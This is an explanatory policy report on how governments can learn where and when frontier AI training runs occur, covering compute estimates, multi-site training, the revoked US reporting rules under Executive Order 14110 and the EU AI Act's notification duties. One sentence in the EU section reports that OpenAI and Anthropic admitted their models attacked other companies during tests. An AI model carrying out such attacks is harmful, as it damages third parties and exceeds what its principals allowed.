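# How Governments Can Learn Where and When Frontier AI Training Runs Are Under Way

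## What a government would need to know about a training run

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. To train one, a developer uses thousands of specialised chips to process an enormous amount of data, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. A frontier training run uses about as much computation as was used to train the largest models of its day. It can occupy one or more industrial buildings for weeks or months, but an official who wanted to inspect, supervise or halt it would have no single place to look it up.

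A regulator that wants to examine a model before its release must first know that a developer is building it. Rival states worry that the other side is further ahead than it admits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues that trusted ways to check claims about AI development could reduce that tension. Most proposals start with the hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects that fill large data centers, use a lot of power and can be counted.

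### Chips, power and checkpoints

An AI chip is a processor built for AI work, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia or Google's TPU. Chips sit in servers and servers in racks, and fast network links join the racks into a cluster that can work on one job. In each step of training, the chips divide a batch of data among themselves and calculate how the model's parameters should change. Because the network must combine their results before the next step can finish, unconnected chips cannot train a model this way, however many there are.

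An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, adds the power used by surrounding equipment and cooling, then adjusts for average draw being below the peak. Its figures come to roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or about 130 megawatts for 100,000 chips.

Hardware fails regularly in a cluster of that size, so the software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters and the state of the training. Engineers restart from the latest checkpoint after a failure. They can also stop at a checkpoint on purpose and resume weeks later or on another cluster, so a run does not have to be continuous or stay in one place.

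The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip or cluster works, corresponds to the car's speed. A compute threshold is a quantity of either kind above which a legal duty applies; the American reporting rules of 2023 used a total of 10^26 operations. Pistillo and colleagues favour such thresholds partly because a developer can estimate the total before training and others can verify it afterwards, but they want lawmakers to use them to trigger closer scrutiny, not as a measure of danger in itself.

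### Four kinds of work on the same chips

During pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a vast and varied body of data. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Researchers also run experiments, mostly smaller training jobs that test a recipe before the company commits a large budget to it. The same chips can be used for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests.

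Reinforcement learning is no longer a small addition to pre-training. Elon Musk's company xAI disclosed that it had used ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. A legal definition of a training run that stopped at the end of pre-training would leave out a growing part of the work.

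Final training runs may use only a small share of a developer's computation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's computation in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving users, and reports that most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments. If that pattern held in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of the company's computation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used under half of the world's supply of AI chips at the end of 2025. A building full of busy AI chips is therefore weak evidence of a frontier run.

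Heavy use of a data center is weak evidence of a frontier training run, even when the user is a frontier developer. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. Running those 23 jobs side by side would fill the site, but none of them would be a frontier run by 2026 standards. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its time generating answers in both cases.

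The start and end of a run are also vague. Experiments lead gradually into the main run, and a developer may keep training the same base model for months while releasing successive versions. Epoch AI's list of large models does not count these versions separately. A workable rule for a government is to add up all the computation that goes into one model, at every stage, and date the run from the start of the first large job. Only someone inside the company can apply this rule.

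### Runs that span several sites

Sastry and colleagues define a cluster as any amount of computing power that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. Including distant parts was mostly a precaution in 2024, but Meta has since described in detail how it trains across buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one data center building, then moved to jobs of more than 100,000 chips in several buildings for Llama 4.

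The method keeps chips that must exchange data constantly within one zone of one building. Each building processes its own share of the training data, and the buildings then exchange their corrections to the parameters. Much of that exchange overlaps with calculation, so slower links between buildings add little time. Li and colleagues report that only 11.3% of the network traffic passed between buildings.

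Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several neighbouring buildings in the same way, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. The buildings were fairly close together in both cases, but Meta's engineers expect to train across regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart, because local grids cannot power the millions of chips they have in mind. A test by NVIDIA suggests that distance alone is not a major obstacle. When NVIDIA divided a training job between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres apart, the chips used 49% of their peak speed for useful training, compared with 51% on a single site. However, the test used 3,072 chips, a small fraction of the number Meta's engineers have in mind.

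A government that counts buildings separately could miss a large training run, because each of several medium-sized buildings could fall below a threshold for cluster speed while the job they share is far above it. Knowing where the buildings are is not enough to tell whether they are connected. Epoch AI treats buildings within about 10 kilometres of each other as one data center, but notes that they may or may not share a network. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported that some people feared distributed training would make it much harder for governments to track who has the computing power for frontier models, but added that multi-gigawatt campuses were still easy to follow.

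### The largest known runs and sites

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. It based these figures on xAI's public statements, which it says are often vague, and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up from Grok 3.

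Estimates for other closed models can be even less reliable. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI may estimate the training computation from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this method on models whose training computation was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use the method for models that reason at length before answering, because their scores also reflect the computation they use while answering.

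No comparable estimate exists for the closed models that led the field in 2026, only guesses. One calculation on the page of *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong forum post, gives 1.3×10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, assuming 300 megawatts of chips ran at 40% of peak speed for three months. The assumptions are reasonable, but nobody outside the company can check them. Growth rates do not settle the figure either. Epoch AI finds that training computation for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, which would put a mid-2026 successor to Grok 4 at 2.5×10^27 FLOP, about twice the figure for Mythos.

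More is known about the data centers than about the training runs. Epoch AI measures a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. By that measure, the record for a single site rose from 100,000 in September 2024 to about 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026. Epoch AI forecast 1.1 million for xAI's Colossus 2 in July 2026, and its *AI data centers* page described that site in November as the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) instead puts the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 second, at about 946. The rankings can differ because some chips do more computation per watt than others, so a government would have to specify which ranking it meant.

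### How quickly a run can be over

The time that a run takes follows from three numbers. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak in the 16-bit number format common in training. Delays in the network and in memory mean that a large job uses perhaps 40% of that. A cluster of 100,000 chips therefore delivers

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4×10^19 FLOP per second,

and 10^26 divided by 4×10^19 is 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 500,000 chips it is about 6 days.

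| Size of run | 100,000 chips | 200,000 chips | 500,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 14 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| 5×10^26 FLOP (about Grok 4) | 145 days | 72 days | 29 days | 14 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 289 days | 145 days | 58 days | 29 days |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak as 1.979×10^15 operations per second in a less precise 8-bit format. Every entry would be half as large for a developer that could train entirely in that format at the same utilization.

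Suppose a law required each developer to report once a quarter which models it was training that day. A 29-day run that began on a random date would have about a one in three chance of being in progress on the reporting day, and a 6-day run about a one in sixteen chance. A report covering the whole quarter would list both runs, but by the reporting day the 29-day run would have ended in about two cases out of three, and the 6-day run almost always.

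The largest runs last longer than this example. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, according to Lee. Grok 4 used 246 million chip-hours, which would take 51 days on the 200,000 chips that xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* claims for its Colossus cluster. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects growth to stop at around nine months, because past that point a developer would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. A developer at that limit can still scale up by using more chips or sites. A government therefore has some time to notice the biggest runs, but it may have almost none to notice a run just above a legal threshold.

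### Four questions and two measures

A government needs to know whether the site exists, what chips it holds, who is using them, and whether those users are now training a frontier model.

One fact about a training run seldom reveals the others. A building permit may show that a data center exists without listing its chips. The owner of the chips is often not the user. Epoch AI's list of the largest sites names SpaceXAI, the present name of xAI, as the owner of the first Colossus and Anthropic as its user, and it names three users for Colossus 2. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, from several cloud companies at once. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many of these systems are open to remote users, so a system's location does not reveal the user's country. Even a government that knows the site, the chips and the user may not know whether the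 user is training a model, testing ideas or answering customers' questions.

Coverage and lag are two measures for comparing the channels through which a government might learn about training sites and runs. Coverage is the share of relevant sites or runs that a channel would capture. Lag is the time between the start of a run and when the government learns of it through that channel. A register of every large data center in a country could have full coverage of domestic sites but contain no information about runs. An employee's tip might arrive within a day of a run's start but concern only one run out of thirty.

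Coverage is hard to calculate because nobody knows the total number of training runs. Epoch AI projected around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 by extrapolating from publicly announced models. Such a count would exclude runs that a company abandons, keeps for internal use or conducts for a military, and those may be the ones a government most wants to find.

Notice can come before a run starts, which makes the lag negative. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which the developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the chips would verify the notice before granting access to them. Officials could then ask questions or set conditions while the plans could still change, though some planned runs never take place. If officials learn of a run while it is under way, they can inspect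 the work in progress, and a checkpoint offers a natural place to pause. If they learn of it afterwards, they can still have the model tested before release and penalize any breach of the rules. By then, however, the finished parameters exist as a file that the developer can use internally and a thief can copy.

### Reasons to withhold the information

Developers have commercial reasons for secrecy. The size and date of a run would help a competitor guess the scale of the next model and when it will appear, and detailed records of what the chips are doing could expose research methods. Sastry and colleagues, who favour more visibility, say its risks include leaks of commercial and strategic information and threats to personal privacy. Monitoring that is too broad would also amount to surveillance of cloud companies' other customers, whose work runs on similar machines. Sastry and colleagues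 therefore recommend that governments exclude small-scale computing from monitoring.

A list of buildings with their chips, tenants and running jobs would help a saboteur or a spy, so whoever collected it would have to protect it.

Some governments could object to outside verification as interference in their domestic affairs, according to the UN brief. The brief also describes a trade-off between transparency and security that is sharpest where even a site's location or computing capacity would reveal strategically valuable information. A state with a military AI program might therefore refuse to say whether the site exists, which is the simplest of the four questions.

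## The reporting rules under Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions on artificial intelligence. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were planning or carrying out large training runs, and from anyone who held a large computing cluster. The reports were meant to answer all four questions. No other American scheme has aimed to cover both training runs and clusters. The Commerce Department carried out one compulsory survey and proposed a rule before President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The proposed rule is detailed enough to work out what officials would have learned and when.

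### Who had to report, and above what size

The order's first reporting requirement applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so (Federal Register, 2023). The term meant broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, public health or safety. The companies had to report any training under way or planned and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights (its parameters) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behavior.

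The second duty applied to companies, individuals and other organizations that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. They had to report its existence, location and computing power. Computing power meant the speed of the chips, not their electricity use, so officials would have had to convert the figure to compare it with a utility's records. A separate part of section 4.2 dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies.

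The order set provisional reporting thresholds for the Commerce Department to use until it wrote its own. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also covered any computing cluster with machines in a single data center, links of more than 100 gigabits per second between them, and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

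A cluster needs 100,000 H100 chips, at 10^15 operations per second each, to reach the order's threshold of 10^20. The largest single site in Epoch AI's data had exactly that many in September 2024, so the threshold started at the size of the industry's largest clusters. But the order did not specify a number format. If the department had counted the H100's faster 8-bit operations, about 50,500 chips would have been enough.

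The two main thresholds, one for training runs and one for computing clusters, did not cover the same activity. A cluster at the threshold of 100,000 H100s needs 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for a training run. Roughly 11,000 H100s could do the same work in nine months, and the developer would have had to report that run even though the cluster itself was too small to be reportable. The gap was wider for biological models, which had a threshold of 10^23 operations. A thousand H100s, 1% of the cluster threshold, could perform that many in about three days.

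### The Defense Production Act

An executive order cannot create a new power over private companies, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the president to make sure American industry can supply the country's defense. It gives the president broad powers to gather information for that purpose by requiring reports and records, inspecting premises and taking sworn testimony. The act mentions studies of what industry can do to support national defense.

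Earlier orders had passed these powers to the Commerce Department and then to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls. BIS already used them to survey industries about their production, supply chains and research, and it treated AI developers as another industry to survey. In the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), BIS argued that makers of military vehicles, signals equipment and security software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which companies could produce the most capable models and whether those models were reliable and secure.

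The same law prohibits the government from publishing or disclosing the answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. This protects the companies, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the collection worked.

### The survey of January 2024

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS later said it had collected information responsive to section 4.2(a), which contained both reporting duties. It did not reveal how many companies received the survey, how many answered, or whether any reported a run above 10^26 operations.

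BIS's description of the survey's recipients did not cover companies that owned a large cluster but only rented it out, so the survey may have missed them even though the order required them to report. BIS also had to know of a developer before it could send it the survey, so the survey was better suited to learning the plans of known companies than to discovering unknown ones.

In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. That range is wide, given that BIS had questioned the likely candidates eight months earlier. BIS may have been deliberately vague to keep the companies' answers confidential, or it may still have been unsure which companies qualified. It also noted, citing Epoch AI, that the threshold for models was above all or virtually all models then in use, so the survey must have been mostly about companies'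 plans.

### The reporting calendar

A single survey goes out of date quickly, and the order called for information "on an ongoing basis". On September 11, 2024, BIS published its proposal to require regular reports, and it invited comments until October 11. The requirement would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. It would not have covered a Chinese company training in China.

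Companies would have emailed BIS every January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 if they were engaged in a reportable activity or planned one within the next six months. An email due on April 15, for example, would have had to include everything planned up to October 15. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 days. The company would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification, with the option of asking for more time. BIS set no deadline for sending its questions.

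Once a company had reported, it would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters if it had nothing new to declare. This would have made it harder for known developers to stop reporting. The binding text did not require such a statement from a company that had never reported, so BIS could not have distinguished a newcomer with no plans from one that was ignoring the rule.

BIS also rewrote the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum speed of the network links from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It specified that peak speed should be counted "without sparsity", which excludes the higher speeds some chips reach by skipping zeros in their calculations. Most importantly, the machines no longer had to be in a single data center. Under the order's wording, a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two data centers could have argued that neither reached the threshold. Under the proposal,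 fast links between the two would have made them one reportable cluster.

That change fit how Meta and Google had begun to train models across several buildings. But the binding text still required the machines to be connected by "data center networking", and BIS did not explain whether a cable between distant regions qualified.

The definition of training was also broad. It included any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and named reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. But the order had counted the computation that went into a model, whereas the proposal counted the computation in a "training run". If a developer had used 6×10^25 operations for pre-training and as many again for reinforcement learning, the model would have exceeded the order's threshold. Under the proposal, the developer could have argued that these were two separate runs,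 each too small to report.

### When officials would have learned of a 29-day run

Suppose a company starts a run of just over 10^26 operations on September 1 and finishes it on September 30. How soon BIS learns of the run depends on when the company decides to go ahead with it. The table assumes that BIS sends its questions on the day it receives the email.

| When the company decides | First notice to BIS | Answers to BIS's questions due |
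|---|---|---|
| By April 15 | April 15, 139 days before the start | May 15, 109 days before the start |
| After April 15 but by July 15 | July 15, 48 days before the start | August 14, 18 days before the start |
| After July 15 | October 15, 44 days after the start | November 14, 74 days after the start |

The first notice of a long-planned run would generally have arrived three to six months before the start, giving officials time to ask questions, arrange an inspection or object. A run that a company had not planned by the previous reporting date could have gone unreported for up to three months after it began, and a 29-day run of this kind would usually have ended before it was reported.

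Companies seldom commit 100,000 chips for a month on impulse, so most runs of this size would probably have been in the first or second row. But a developer could also cross the threshold without having planned to. It might expect a job to use 8×10^25 operations and then extend it because the model was still improving, move a run forward after a competitor's release, or turn an experiment into a full run. BIS did not define how firm an intention had to be before it counted as a plan, and a company that wanted to keep its options secret could have described several possible runs as undecided until the last moment.

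The proposal was also inconsistent about runs that had already ended. In its explanation, BIS wrote that companies would report activities from the past quarter as well as those planned for the next six months, but the binding paragraph on what the quarterly email had to contain mentioned only plans. A company that decided on a run in August and finished it in September could have relied on that paragraph to leave the run out of its October email. BIS could have corrected the wording in a final rule.

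BIS also would not have learned promptly that a planned run had started. A company that reported in April that it planned to train a model by October could have begun in May, and its next notice would not have been due until July 15. To find out what was running on a particular day, officials would have had to ask the company, which had 30 days to reply under the standard procedure.

### Matching runs to buildings

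The order set separate reporting requirements for training runs and computing clusters. Developers had to describe their training activities, and cluster holders had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Developers did not have to name the cluster they would use, nor did holders have to name their tenants or their tenants' jobs. Under the proposed rule, one office at BIS would have received both kinds of notice at the same email address, but the notices would have had no common entry linking a run to its cluster.

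BIS could have matched a training run to its cluster by company name if the company trained on its own chips and had only one large cluster. If the company had several, BIS could not have told from the name which one it was using. Matching would have been hardest for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing power, because the run would have been reported under the developer's name and the clusters under the names of the companies that rented them out. A run on a cluster below the reporting threshold would have had no cluster report to match.

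Even the location of a cluster was less certain to reach BIS than the order suggests. BIS repeated the duty to report location in the introduction to its proposal, but left it out of the four topics its questions had to cover: training activities, model weights, red-team results, and other matters of safety or national security. Three of the four were written for model developers rather than building owners.

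BIS could have solved both problems without changing the rule, because its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. It could have asked every developer which cluster it would use, and every cluster holder where its cluster was and who was renting it. The question about physical protection of the training process would have been hard to answer without revealing something about the site. With at most 15 companies, an official could have compared the answers by hand. The weakness was that matching a run to a building depended on a questionnaire that BIS would write later.

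### Objections and replies

One objection is that Congress passed the Defense Production Act to keep factories supplying the armed forces, not to supervise commercial software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was asking for results from tests of whether a model could copy itself or make biological weapons easier to produce, which is quite different from surveying industrial capacity. When BIS announced the proposal, it cited both national defense and protection against abuses that could undermine global security. A company could have used that statement as evidence that the real purpose was safety regulation.

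BIS answered that unreliable or easily hacked models would be useless to defense contractors, so the safety of models was a question of industrial capacity. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told TechTarget that BIS was "clearly operating within its mandate" in collecting data on an industry that could affect national defense. His argument is strongest for the number, location and speed of the country's largest clusters, which are as much a matter of industrial capacity as the number of its shipyards. The case for demanding a developer's red-team results is weaker, and a narrower rule could have dropped them without losing any information about where runs were taking place. The order was revoked before BIS issued a final rule that a court could review.

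The burden on companies was modest. BIS estimated it at 5,000 hours a year for all respondents together, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. It described the companies as well-resourced, and the first notice was only an email. The total would have risen, though, if the industry had grown and BIS had left the thresholds unchanged, because more companies would have had to report.

The security of the data is a more serious concern. A complete file would have contained companies' training plans for the next six months, the locations of their clusters and descriptions of how they protected their models. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The confidentiality provisions of the Defense Production Act restrict what officials may disclose, but they don't prevent a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the agency's computers.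 Sending the first notices by ordinary email would have been insecure. BIS could have reduced the risk by storing the locations separately from the training plans, though this would have made the two harder to match.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated as training runs and clusters grow. In 2024 almost no model had used 10^26 operations, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, used five times that many. By May 2026, the largest single site had more than seven times the computing capacity of the cluster threshold. The order allowed for this growth by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly, and BIS expected the updates to limit the number of companies that had to report.

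BIS was slow to update the thresholds. Its proposal came more than ten months after the order and left both main thresholds unchanged, although frontier training computation would have grown about fourfold in that time at the rate Epoch AI has measured. Thresholds that are too low still cover frontier runs, but they also require reports on smaller ones, which take companies and officials time. Coverage would have been at greater risk if an update had raised the threshold too far, or if a developer had planned its runs to stay just below it.

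The scheme depended on honest answers, a weakness that none of the objections addressed. The Defense Production Act would have allowed BIS to inspect premises and question people under oath, but the proposal did not provide for routine inspections or checks against other records. With full compliance, the scheme could have covered nearly all American developers, but BIS would have needed another source of information to verify that compliance.

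### The revocation and the unfinished rule

Trump revoked the order shortly after taking office on January 20, 2025, according to the law firm Taft's *Federal AI De-Regulation Begins With Day One of Trump Administration*. BIS had not issued a final rule by then, so the quarterly reports never began. Congress did not replace the order with a law. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* reports that Washington had struggled to advance AI legislation apart from the order. Since then the federal government has relied largely on voluntary arrangements with developers.

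It is less clear what happened to the proposal itself. The Commerce Department's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed it under "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* explains that this heading covers final actions an agency expects to take within 12 months, and that withdrawn rules are listed among the completed actions. The proposal was therefore still formally pending months after the order behind it was revoked. This is weak evidence that anyone meant to finish it, since the agency may just not have removed an old entry.

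Later documents suggest that the Department of Commerce has neglected the AI reporting rule. The department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 lists three important actions for BIS, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones, but not the reporting rule. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2026 summary of the department's agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not include the rule in its list of withdrawn rules. The summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so this omission is weak evidence that the rule is still pending. There is no clear public evidence that the department has formally withdrawn the rule, and no sign that it is still working on it.

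The revocation of the order did not change the Defense Production Act. The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* names the act and the order as the main legal grounds for BIS's proposed reporting requirements. A president who wanted this information again could direct BIS to send another survey without waiting for Congress. The answers from early 2024 would be of little help now, because they described the plans of companies whose largest runs have since grown several times over.

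## The European Union's duty to notify large models

The United States never finished its reporting rule, but the European Union's has been in force since August 2025. The EU's AI Act treats AI models as products, so its duties depend on where a company offers a model, not where the company trained it. A company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market under its own name is the model's "provider". Providers of the most capable models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, whose AI Office supervises them.

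### The threshold and the two-week deadline

Article 51 of the act creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which includes any model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. At the speeds assumed in the earlier 29-day calculation, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in just under three days.

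Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The second trigger could give officials early notice, but the article does not define when a company knows this.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects developers to estimate the total training computation before they start the main pre-training run, since they have to plan a large run and reserve the chips in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the developer must keep tracking the computation it has used and expects to use, and notify the Commission as soon as it can see that the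 model will exceed the threshold.

Notice can therefore arrive before training, but the guidelines set no minimum gap between the estimate and the start of the run. If a developer finished its estimate the day before training began and took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the Commission would learn of a 29-day run on day 13, almost halfway through. It would learn of a 10^25 run on the same 100,000 chips about ten days after the run ended. Both notices would still come much sooner than the proposed American rule required, since an unplanned run could have gone unreported for up to three months under that rule.

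The guidelines are not binding on companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. A developer could argue that an early estimate is a forecast and that it "knows" only later. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* is consistent with the guidelines, describing the duty as one to notify "when developing" such a model.

### What counts towards the total

The EU's method of counting computation closes a gap in the American proposal, which might have allowed a developer to treat pre-training and reinforcement learning as separate runs. The European Commission adds up all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. It treats everything the developer does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

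Under that rule, if a developer notifies the Commission of a model and then runs a much larger reinforcement learning job on it six months later, the job does not create a new model, and the guidelines do not mention a second notice. The provider must keep its documentation up to date, but the Commission would have to ask for it.

The exclusions matter more. A developer does not have to count failed experiments, tests of the model, or the computation used to train a "parent" model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. A company could train a very large parent, keep it in-house and sell only the smaller model. The smaller model's total would include the computation used to generate the parent's output but would leave out the parent's training run, which might be the largest the company had ever carried out.

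Estimates may also be off by up to 30%, so a model honestly estimated at 8×10^24 could turn out to be slightly over the threshold. This matters for models near the threshold but hardly at all for frontier runs. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is fifty times the threshold.

### What the notification contains

The notification has to prove little more than that the model meets the threshold. The European Commission asks for the estimated computation to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25 FLOP, and an explanation of how the provider estimated it. It does not ask for the name of the data center, the owner of the chips or the start date of training.

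Some of this could emerge from the description of the method. The guidelines offer two formulas, and the provider may choose either. The first works from the hardware, like the earlier 29-day calculation. A provider that showed its working would reveal how many chips it was using and for how long, which would narrow the search to a few sites. The second formula, for common types of language model, is

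C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the total computation, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. It reveals nothing about the hardware. A company that wanted to keep its cluster secret would choose the second, and the guidelines would not object.

The act also requires more detailed technical documentation. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, including the model's design, the training data, the computation used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, turns this list into a standard form. The form's headings include compute and energy use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Neither the annex nor the form includes the address of the building where the training takes place.

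Providers keep this documentation themselves. Under the code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), the AI Office receives it only on request, and each request must state its legal basis and cover only what is strictly necessary at that time. Notifications go to the AI Office automatically. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies file them through EU SEND, a platform that protects their confidentiality. This is safer than the ordinary email that the American proposal relied on.

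### The power to ask for more

Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and other information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying with the act. This power and the power to fine began on August 2, 2026, so a company that ignored the notification duty during its first year faced no fine in that period. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

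The AI Office used the power within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the first requests to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29 and describes two sets of questions. One went to developers and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and covered those summaries and copyright.

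The Commission did not name the recipients at first. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch) later identified OpenAI and Anthropic, after both had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests. By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These accounts describe questions about how companies protect and document their models, but do not mention any about which training runs are under way or where.

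The AI Office could probably ask where a model is being trained. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and it would be hard to judge the security of that infrastructure without knowing where it is. But a request goes to a company the Commission already knows about, and the reply takes time. If a company has not notified the Commission of a model, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and impose a fine, but only if it has learned of the model from another source.

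The AI Office may also get information informally. The European Commission encourages providers to cooperate with its staff during training, and warns those who have not signed the code of practice to expect more requests. The Office could answer all four questions this way if a company is willing, but such cooperation leaves no public record by which to judge it.

### A developer that trains outside the EU

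Suppose an American company finishes its estimate on August 25, then trains a model with 10^26 FLOP in Texas from September 1 to September 30. The company has no office or data center in Europe.

If the company intends to sell the model in the EU, the European Commission would expect a notice by September 8, a week after the start, wherever the training takes place. The company might still have a legal argument for waiting. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research and development before then. On a strict reading, a company that has not yet sold anything is not a provider, and its partly trained model is not yet a general-purpose model under the act. The Commission's reading makes better sense of the words "will be met", which would have little purpose if the duty began only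 at release, but no court has settled the question.

The company might instead plan to sell only in the United States, then change its mind on March 15. Even if it notified the Commission two weeks later, on March 29, the notice would arrive 209 days after training started.

A company that never offers its model in the EU does not have to give notice, but the guidelines set two limits on this. First, a model that stays inside the company still counts as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Second, if another firm builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the original developer becomes the provider unless it has clearly excluded the EU market. If it has excluded the EU, the duties pass to the other firm, which may know very little about how the model was trained.

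A model that a laboratory uses only for its own research in California would probably fall outside both rules, as would a Chinese military model. The rules therefore cover commercial models intended for European customers well, but cover secret or purely internal models poorly.

### A second database, of buildings

The EU collects information about data centers under a separate law, the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive. It applies to data centers in the EU with computing equipment that demands at least 500 kilowatts of power, enough for roughly 400 H100s. Those chips would need about two years to perform 10^25 operations, so any single site that could cross the AI Act's threshold in a reasonable time is large enough to meet the directive's size threshold. The directive exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection.

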